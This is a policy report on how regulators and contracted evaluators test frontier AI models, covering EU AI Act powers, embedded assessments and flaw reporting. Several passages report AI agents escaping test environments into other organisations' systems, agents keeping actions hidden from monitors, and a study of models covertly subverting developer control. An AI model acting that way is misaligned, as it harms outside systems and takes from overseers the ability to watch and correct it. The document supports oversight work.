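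The regulation of July 2026 specifies what the Commission can ask for in an evaluation. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and it can include:

- the API and the company's internal access
- the source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
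- tools to inspect and change the state of the system while it answers
- every level of access that the company gives its own employees

On paper, this access is at least as deep as the highest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed for outside evaluators. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the service. At 100 runs a minute, the 30,000 runs needed to rule out a rare failure would take five hours instead of three weeks. The developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint seriously hinders the evaluation. Such constraints could include a rate limit meant for ordinary customers or a filter that blocks the Commission's questions.

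The Commission can require a developer to turn off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, to the extent needed to protect their integrity and confidentiality. This should prevent the developer from obtaining the test questions. The order doesn't prove that the logging is off, so a suspicious evaluator would still want to check the servers or run the model elsewhere. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

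The regulation's list doesn't mention experiments on users or records of their conversations. The Commission could request such records under Article 91 if it needed them to assess compliance, but it would have to respect the users' privacy.

### Who tests for the Commission?

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It checks whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with any developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. It also considers whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before.

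A contract within the 12 months doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission must consider it but can decide that it doesn't matter. This discretion is sensible because a strict ban would exclude many of the few people who have tested a leading model, but it also makes the rule's strength depend on how the Commission applies it.

The developer can object that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but it has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves either claim, or if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt later. Under most voluntary arrangements, the developer picks the evaluator or can at least turn one down.

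Experts can come from an open call for applications, from a standing list that the Commission draws up after such a call, or directly from its scientific panel. The Commission can also hire evaluators through public procurement.

### The panel of 60

The scientific panel's 60 independent experts advise the AI Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

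The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", a warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a concrete risk in the EU or meet the conditions for being classified as a model with systemic risk. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the panel must state the facts and its reasons, and it can include information it gathered on its own initiative.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's procedure for alerts. More than half of the members have to support an alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or demand changes. It can ask the panel for more evidence, and the two weeks then start only when the alert is complete. The Office informs the AI Board before it acts, or closes the alert if it decides not to act.

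The panel can't order a developer to do anything, but it can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf. One member leads each task as rapporteur and needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members, to make such a request. The rapporteur must also show that the work would fail without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. If the AI Office agrees, only the rapporteur and up to two contributors can see the answer, for a limited time.

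These thresholds protect companies from requests that only one or two experts want, but they also make it harder to pursue an early suspicion. An expert who suspects that a model encourages dependence might need the company's records to persuade 30 colleagues, but would first have to persuade enough of them to ask for the records.

Panel members serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew. They can't work for a developer during that time or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes their names, CVs and declarations of interests. It also has to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, unless this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

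### Why academics can't apply for this access

A psychologist can't use these powers for her own study of how a chatbot treats people with insomnia, because the Commission decides which model to evaluate, why and with what access. Anyone who answers its call is applying to work for the Commission, as a consultant might. If she is chosen, she tests what the Commission wants tested and has to keep the company's secrets. The regulation gives her no right to publish a paper on the results.

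The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, under which researchers propose their own question.

The psychologist can still influence what the Commission examines. If she publishes her results, a panel member may cite them in an alert. If at least three members ask, the panel can hold a public hearing to gather evidence, and she could offer to speak. She could also use the complaint tool that the AI Office opened in the summer of 2026. The office also launched a separate tool for whistleblowers, which an employee could use if they know that the company has seen the same problem in its records.

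Companies that build products on someone else's model have a legal right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, as a law-firm article on Mondaq explains. If their complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission has to hear them before it drops the case. A hospital that builds a patient advice service on the model might qualify, but a researcher who only studies the model wouldn't.

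### The first requests

The Commission first used these powers in the last full week of August 2026, about three weeks after it received them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. The article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right, because the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had confirmed the requests by 26 August. She said that the Commission had used its powers that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

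Virkkunen's statement is consistent with 24 August, a Monday, but doesn't specify the day. Mätzler was well placed to know the date because his firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office. The other date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post from the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions.

Some of the Commission's questions directly concerned outside research. It asked how much access developers give to external evaluators, what they do with outside advice on safety, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. It also asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. The answers could show which companies have given access to the evaluators that the code of practice requires. But the answers go to the Commission, and the public may never see them.

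A separate set of questions dealt with copyright. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received those, but TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying that about 10 companies got questions on safety and about 20 on copyright. Her figures fit better with the Commission's statement in September that it had written to more than 30 companies altogether. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

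Virkkunen also said that the Commission had sent the companies guidance on conducting external evaluations. She stressed that evaluators of the latest models need great expertise and enough time. The guidance could influence how companies treat evaluators before the Commission fines anyone, because a company that ignored it would have to explain why.

The companies did reply, but it is less clear what would have happened to one that didn't. Developers must answer requests under Article 91, and the Act allows fines if they don't. But Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and Euractiv writes that a company that didn't reply would get a second request, this time with the threat of a fine.

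In early November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems that summer. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the office wanted to know how many such incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

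She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Requesting information can't solve that problem, because a developer can hand over only what it has recorded or can find out. The Commission would itself have to test the model, or send in people who can.

No evaluation under Article 92 is publicly known to have started. Virkkunen said in November that the AI Office was still analysing the answers to the August requests, and spoke of investigations only as a possibility. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the office has been checking since August whether companies control their large models properly, but this refers to its general supervision. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so one could have begun without public notice.

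The AI Office may not be able to run many evaluations at once. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An equal split would leave fewer than four people for each of the roughly ten companies that received safety questions, and some of those companies sell several models. Outside experts could help, but the office's staff would still have to appoint them, agree on the tests and judge the results.

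### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the British government's science and technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the standards agency NIST. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered major new models before and after their release.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes what such an agreement can achieve. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and a computer on the user's behalf, and later tested the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's computer session and pose as the user on websites where she was logged in, such as an online pharmacy.

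CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. A procedure with a notice period and a right of reply could not have led to a fix that quickly. But OpenAI wanted the flaws fixed as much as CAISI did, so the case doesn't show how quickly a company would act on a finding that its chatbot keeps lonely people talking.

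The British institute worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI, the institute sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led the company to make changes. Outsiders can't easily check how serious the remaining weaknesses were.

CAISI needs no agreement to study a model whose weights are public. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents based on the most secure of them were more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work than agents based on leading American models, by a factor of 12 on average. The American government presented the results as a reason to prefer American AI, so it had an interest in the outcome. But other researchers can download the same models and repeat the tests, which they can't do with CAISI's work on ChatGPT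 Agent.

### What American states have added

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and whether they use third parties to do so. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by saying that it used none. An earlier draft would have required independent audits every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

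California's law protects certain employees who report dangers, but not outside academics who find the same dangers. Under the law, the state will also start planning a public computing cluster. If the state funds it, the cluster could help universities that can't afford to run large open models.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. Like California's law, it gives outside researchers no right to test a closed model and no protection if the developer closes their accounts. Both laws focus on disasters with many deaths or enormous damage, so a company could comply without disclosing, for example, how its chatbot affects users' sleep.

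### Orders and agreements compared

Agreements have so far produced results faster than legal demands. CAISI already had a working relationship with OpenAI when it found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and its report went to engineers who could act on it. The Commission sent its first questions within a month of getting its powers, but about ten weeks later it was still analysing the answers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Commission was checking whether whole companies obey the law. If a developer doesn't want to cooperate, an order with a deadline is quicker, because the developer can ignore an invitation indefinitely.

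The Commission is legally entitled to access anything in a model that its evaluation requires, while the British and American institutes get what the company offers. The institutes have already tested leading models using non-public details of their safeguards, but the Commission has yet to show that it can use its wider access well. Access to a large model's weights is of little use to an authority without the computers to run them or the staff to examine them.

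Neither a legal demand nor an agreement guarantees that the public learns the results. The Commission must protect business secrets, and the 2026 regulation doesn't require it to publish an evaluation. Testers working under an agreement have to consider whether the company will give them access again after a critical report. A public authority has the most freedom to publish when it tests a model that anyone can download.

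Either side can usually let a voluntary agreement lapse, and a new government can change what its institute works on. The American institute got its present name and a new emphasis on security and innovation in June 2025. The Commission's powers, by contrast, last until the EU changes the law, and a developer that sells its model in Europe can't avoid them by refusing to sign the code of practice.

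A legal power is of little use if the authority is afraid to use it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under another digital law, Donald Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers firmly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

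The August requests partly answer that appeal, because the Commission acted early and asked about external evaluation. But companies can reply to the requests without letting anyone test their models. The first evaluation under Article 92 will better show whether the Commission can get the access it has a right to. Until then, developers will have little experience of its powers, though fear of them may already make some developers readier to cooperate.

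## Which contract terms keep a joint study independent?

Where no law gives outside researchers access to a developer's models and records, a contract determines what they can see and publish. In 2026, developers and evaluators agreed to several such contracts for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company. Most of these assessments cover models that are in training or used only by the company's own staff, rather than released models. But the parties have described their terms unusually openly, and a university that studies a chatbot with its developer has to settle the same points.

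### Six days inside OpenAI

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first embedded assessment, which METR carried out in March 2026. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July led to a more hurried assessment. OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, for two days. It then asked them back twice, for six days in all, Mother Jones reports. They couldn't query the main model involved or look directly at the data from OpenAI's infrastructure.

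The three investigators also had far too much to read. Hugging Face alone recovered roughly 17,600 actions by the agents, according to SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. At one minute per action, reading them all would take three people 12 eight-hour days, twice as long as the investigators had on site. They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said that researchers lacked good methods for working out what many agents are doing together and why.

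A better contract would have solved some of these problems. With more days on site, the investigators could have read more of the records themselves. With access to query the model, they could have put it in a similar situation to see whether it acted the same way. But no contract could have given them a reliable way to infer the aims of a large group of agents from its records.

As the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, evaluators who can see everything still need a method for drawing conclusions from what they see. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools evaluators use to search agents' records also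 need evaluation. Contract terms therefore matter because of what they let an evaluator conclude, and even a long list of permissions may not be enough to answer a study's main question.

### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving embedded evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on 12 September. In late September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed a White House accord promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and NPR describes evaluators as working without uniform rules and from a weaker negotiating position.

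Between the pledges and the accord, a group of evaluators tried to define what the companies had promised. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets five conditions:

- No AI company owns or governs the evaluator, has other significant business with it or makes a payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest.
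- Companies embed several organisations with expertise in different risks, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators have funding that would survive them.
- Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior staff who assess comparable risks, and can talk to relevant staff one to one. Sensitive data about customers is an exception.

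Many of the signatories work for evaluators and would gain from such terms. That is a reason to check what each condition protects, but not to dismiss the list.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research and METR test models for dangerous behaviour, Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcements at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones give further terms.

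| | Scope | People and duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant data and test results, monitoring records, authorised staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may request redactions |
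| **Goodfire** | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Not reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a later test of its monitoring under discussion | Not reported | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records for that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
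| **Transluce** | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Not reported | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model is rewarded when its attempts succeed. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Apollo had not said when its four months would start, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

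In early October, Anthropic had already named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. By the middle of the month it had also given six METR researchers employee-level access, according to the reactions in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. METR was also investigating the summer's break-outs by Claude models. Anthropic has begun to keep its pledge, but it is too early to judge what the evaluators can do with their access.

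### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work with one another. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI gives each assessor different terms and has the last word on much of what they investigate. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

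OpenAI replies that no standard exists yet for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time and to share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for the safety claims that matter most.

The critics are right that OpenAI's pledge offers less access than an employee normally has. The announcement offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". OpenAI is also right that the industry has not agreed on a standard, and Anthropic says the same about access, reporting and funding. But OpenAI could have started from the conditions the Forum had published two months before the announcement, or from the employee-level access METR had received at Anthropic a month before it.

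The agreements are still a large improvement on the summer, when three people had six days each, or 18 working days in total. Apollo's six people will have about 500. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the subjects, but he says OpenAI hasn't done what Altman promised, and he hopes the pilot will serve as a bridge. His view seems the fairest reading of the terms so far.

### Who pays?

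An evaluator whose income depends on a developer can favor it without falsifying anything. She may drop a finding she could have confirmed with another week's work, or describe a serious fault in milder words, because she hopes for another contract.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its assessment. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. This arrangement seems to conflict with the Forum's condition that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company. Faculty's team may do excellent work, but Accenture would risk losing more than the evaluation fee if the team embarrassed Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell whether that risk affected the report.

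Goodfire's independence is less clear. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but Mowshowitz still thinks its work looks a lot like a contract job for OpenAI, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. Such work can make models safer, but readers shouldn't treat it as an audit.

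Nonprofits that bring their own money avoid much of this problem, and Anthropic is discussing pilots with some of them. Their donors may have strong views about AI too, so these nonprofits should disclose who funds them. Grants are also limited, and if a team runs out of money, charging the company would change their relationship.

Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they urge the field to look urgently for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, several developers could pay into a fund whose trustees choose and pay the evaluators. A developer could still complain about a report, but it couldn't cut off the evaluator's next grant. Even a simple contract can help if the developer pays a fixed sum in advance and can't reclaim it because of the results.

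### Who picks the team and the question?

According to Mother Jones, OpenAI chose all four of its assessors and in many cases can approve each member of their teams. A developer that can choose who writes a report may be able to get a mild one without editing it. It could pick an organisation that rarely finds problems, or reject the researcher most likely to find them.

Developers need some control over who evaluates their models. Reuters has reported that they worry evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting staff, supervising their work and agreeing cooling-off periods before they can join a competitor. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods to apply in both directions, so that an auditor also can't assess a company she has just left. They would also standardise the terms of engagement, which would make it harder for a company to shop around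 for a lenient auditor. A contract could let the developer reject a researcher only for a stated security reason, and let the evaluator publish how many people the developer rejected.

The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of researchers. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting control, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. All four are important, but OpenAI could pass on every one and still have a serious problem elsewhere. METR sets its own priorities, but only within the one training run the agreement covers. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than what METR proposed in October.

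A narrow question also has advantages. The security specialist Jacob Krell said of METR's team at Anthropic that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Six people can test four claims more thoroughly than they can inspect a whole company. OpenAI earlier described its outside testing as open-ended work in which teams apply their own methods. A narrow question restricts researchers less when they can choose their methods.

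An agreed scope can keep evaluators from following evidence that leads outside it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer give evaluators any further information they request, unless it has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is. If the report lists the refusals, readers can judge whether the company looked safe only because the question was too narrow.

### Whom may the evaluators interview?

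Staff know things that aren't in any record, such as which warnings their team decided to ignore. Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest candidates. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI adds that assessors can ask to talk to people it hasn't authorised.

A developer that lists which staff may speak to the evaluator could skew the result even if everyone on the list told the truth. It might authorise the people who built the safeguards and leave out an engineer who thinks they don't work. That engineer could still come forward, but only if she was willing to let her employer know. The Forum's condition of "candid and direct one-on-one communication" would avoid this problem. A company that insists on a list could at least let the evaluator pick names at random from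 the relevant teams.

The question of independence is more pressing because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October, shortly before the agreements. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

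Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him only one reason for firing him, the way he had communicated with METR, and did so orally and without details. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a joint letter, the three researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

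OpenAI rejects this account. It says an internal investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a longer statement in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says the breach went beyond what their letter describes and had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It said it usually keeps employment matters private and gave no further details. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, though OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

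Nobody outside the company can decide between these accounts on the published evidence. The researchers have an interest in defending their reputations, as OpenAI does in defending its decision. Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but six weeks later it signed an agreement with METR, though a narrower one than METR had wanted.

The dismissals can still affect the new assessments, whoever is right. An authorised employee who remembers them may answer only the question she is asked and leave out a doubt she would have mentioned a year ago, and the evaluators would have no way to notice. The Forum's clause on retaliation covers the evaluators but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. A developer could fill this gap by telling each employee in writing what she may discuss, naming someone who decides doubtful cases quickly, and promising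 not to punish an honest mistake. Clear rules would also protect the developer, because an employee who ignored them could hardly claim she was only doing her job.

### What may the company strike out?

Apollo has published its terms with OpenAI on redaction. It will write two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on tests, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. Each will give its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can still assess them.

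A stricter rule applies to what OpenAI employees tell Apollo. Apollo can't publish it "unless OpenAI provides formal attestation, or we can independently establish the finding". An attestation is a formal statement by OpenAI that the information is true. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a monitor's warnings for three weeks. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI confirms it. Otherwise, Apollo can look for the warnings in the records and publish what it finds. But OpenAI can withhold records because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. In the worst case, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined an attestation, so readers would know that something was missing but not how serious it was.

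The rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or repeat gossip, and a published error could do real damage. The right to disclose a refusal also gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse lightly. A stronger version would let an impartial third party hear from the engineer, see the records, and decide whether the evidence is strong enough to publish the finding.

Earlier assessments gave evaluators less control over what was published. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, apparently separate from the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. The researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, but the public received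 only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own where it had done so.

A reader of that summary can't tell whether the most damaging part has been left out. Apollo's right to explain the redactions is a clear improvement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. Competitors agreed to take part in the same exercise because of these terms, but the terms also gave each company a say over what evidence against it was published.

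Apollo Research has argued that an outsider can add credibility by examining sensitive material and reporting only the conclusion. This can work for a simple question, such as whether a certain kind of data was in the training set. It works less well for a judgement about how dangerous a model is, since other experts may want to dispute the reasoning. Readers also have to trust the evaluator completely, which makes it more important how the evaluator is funded and selected.

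Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the company a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether a redaction is material to the conclusions. The Forum adds that redactions should be time-limited, so that details useful to an attacker can be published once the company has fixed the fault. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors before publication. They would also have the unredacted report go to the company's board, which could then act on findings withheld from the public, and in some cases to regulators.

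Legal risk gives developers another reason to control a report's wording. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, according to ITPro. An evaluator's report could become evidence in such a case. Charnock and colleagues advise the parties to agree beforehand what happens if a court or authority demands the evaluator's material. Otherwise, the developer's lawyers may decide during the study that a shorter report would be safer.

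### What happens when access ends?

After the summer pilot, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using. The two organisations said they had not verified the fixes. The patches may well work, but the only public evidence is OpenAI's own statement. A contract can avoid this by letting evaluators return briefly to repeat the successful attacks.

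Evaluators may also discover their own mistakes after they leave. SC Media's commentary uses this summer's accidents to argue that testing contracts need rights that continue after the work ends. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from third-party test environments. The test company Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed publicly to one fault in a single test scenario. If researchers learn of such a fault three months after a study, they need to know which runs it affected. They can find out only if someone recorded the model version, the settings and any changes, and if the contract lets them see that record.

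OpenAI calls its agreements a first phase, so its assessors also have to consider whether it will invite them back for a second. The Forum wants funding that continues even after unflattering findings, but funding wouldn't restore an evaluator's access. A contract for a fixed series of assessments would help more, because the company couldn't drop the evaluator after the first unfavorable result.

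Charnock and colleagues would go further and make assessments continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a targeted investigation after any serious incident. The developer would publish its response to the recommendations and report its progress. If it ignored a serious concern, the evaluators could go to its board or another oversight body and, in time, to a government authority if everything else failed. Continuous assessment would make it harder for a company to delay its response until the evaluators had left. But evaluators who work alongside a company for years can adopt its view of its problems, so some of them need to be replaced from time to time.

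### What carries over to released models

A university that wants to study how a released chatbot affects poor sleepers needs less access than Apollo has. It needs usage records, the exact versions and filters in use, and someone who knows what data exist, but it has little use for the company's internal messages. Other researchers can also check some of the findings by putting the same questions to the chatbot through ordinary accounts, which they can't do with an unreleased model.

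The terms on money, staff and publication carry over almost unchanged. If the developer pays, it should commit the full sum at the start. The university should choose its own team and publish its main questions before it sees any data, so that neither side can drop awkward questions unnoticed. The university also needs the right to question the engineers who changed the product during the study. Otherwise, its researchers could have to depend on the company to tell them what they were testing, as the academics in Meta's election studies did.

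Redaction terms must also protect the users whose records are studied, because they had no part in the contract. Their conversations should stay private even when publishing them would make the finding more convincing. But the developer could use privacy as an excuse to withhold figures that identify nobody, such as the share of conversations in which the chatbot discouraged a visit to the doctor. The contract should therefore list in advance the tables that the researchers may publish regardless of the results. It should also set a deadline for the developer's comments, such as the 30 business days in the EU code.

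When the developer stops providing access, the university should keep the analysis code, the aggregated data and a record of every model version. It should also be able to rerun the main analysis if someone finds an error. If the conversations can't leave the developer's machines, the university should be able to rerun it there.

Researchers can start from AEF-1, a set of standard terms offered by the Forum. The Forum lists early adopters, including Transluce, which used the terms for a mental health evaluation. It also says that embedded evaluators should complement broader access for independent researchers, not replace it. A university has a bargaining advantage over an embedded evaluator because, if the developer refuses acceptable terms for a study of a released model, the researchers can begin without it, using volunteers and an ordinary account, and report in the paper which terms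 the company refused.

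## What happens to a finding after it is made?

Suppose a pharmacist at a university hospital tests how a popular chatbot advises people who sleep badly. If a user mentions her opioid painkiller and asks about a sleeping pill in the same message, the chatbot almost always warns her that taking both can dangerously slow her breathing. If she mentioned the painkiller 20 messages earlier, the chatbot leaves out the warning in 72 of 600 test conversations (12%). The example is fictional but realistic, because the flaw appears in the kind of long conversation many users have, without any trick to provoke it. The pharmacist wants the developer to fix the flaw before somebody gets hurt.

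### Writing the report

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report in place of a screenshot of one bad answer, which wouldn't help the developer much. It summarises *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre and Appel wrote with 32 others, and points to harms that AI systems already cause, including bad mental health advice and sexual images of people who never consented. Some of the researchers behind the proposal had earlier found a flaw in OpenAI's GPT-3.5, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

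Following their format, the pharmacist would send:

- the name of the system and the time of each test
- a description of the flaw and the steps that reproduce it
- the developer's own policy that the flaw violates, such as a published rule that the model should warn users of serious medical risks
- tags that help the developer decide how urgent the repair is
- the failure rate for relevant prompts, here 12% in long conversations and 1% in short ones

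The failure rate matters because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, whereas many software bugs appear whenever someone repeats the right steps. If the developer's staff try the pharmacist's conversation five times, there is a 53% chance they will see no failure (0.88⁵), and they may close the case. With 600 runs, she can tell them that the true rate is probably between 9% and 15%, and that they should run the test a few hundred times themselves.

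Developers need to know exactly what the researcher tested. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, nine of them from AI companies. The companies wanted to know the model, its version, whether the user reached it through a website, an API or another firm's product, and the user's location, because local laws differ. Most of the reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. Recipients of these reports also wanted to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, but only two of the forms have a field for this.

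### Finding someone to send it to

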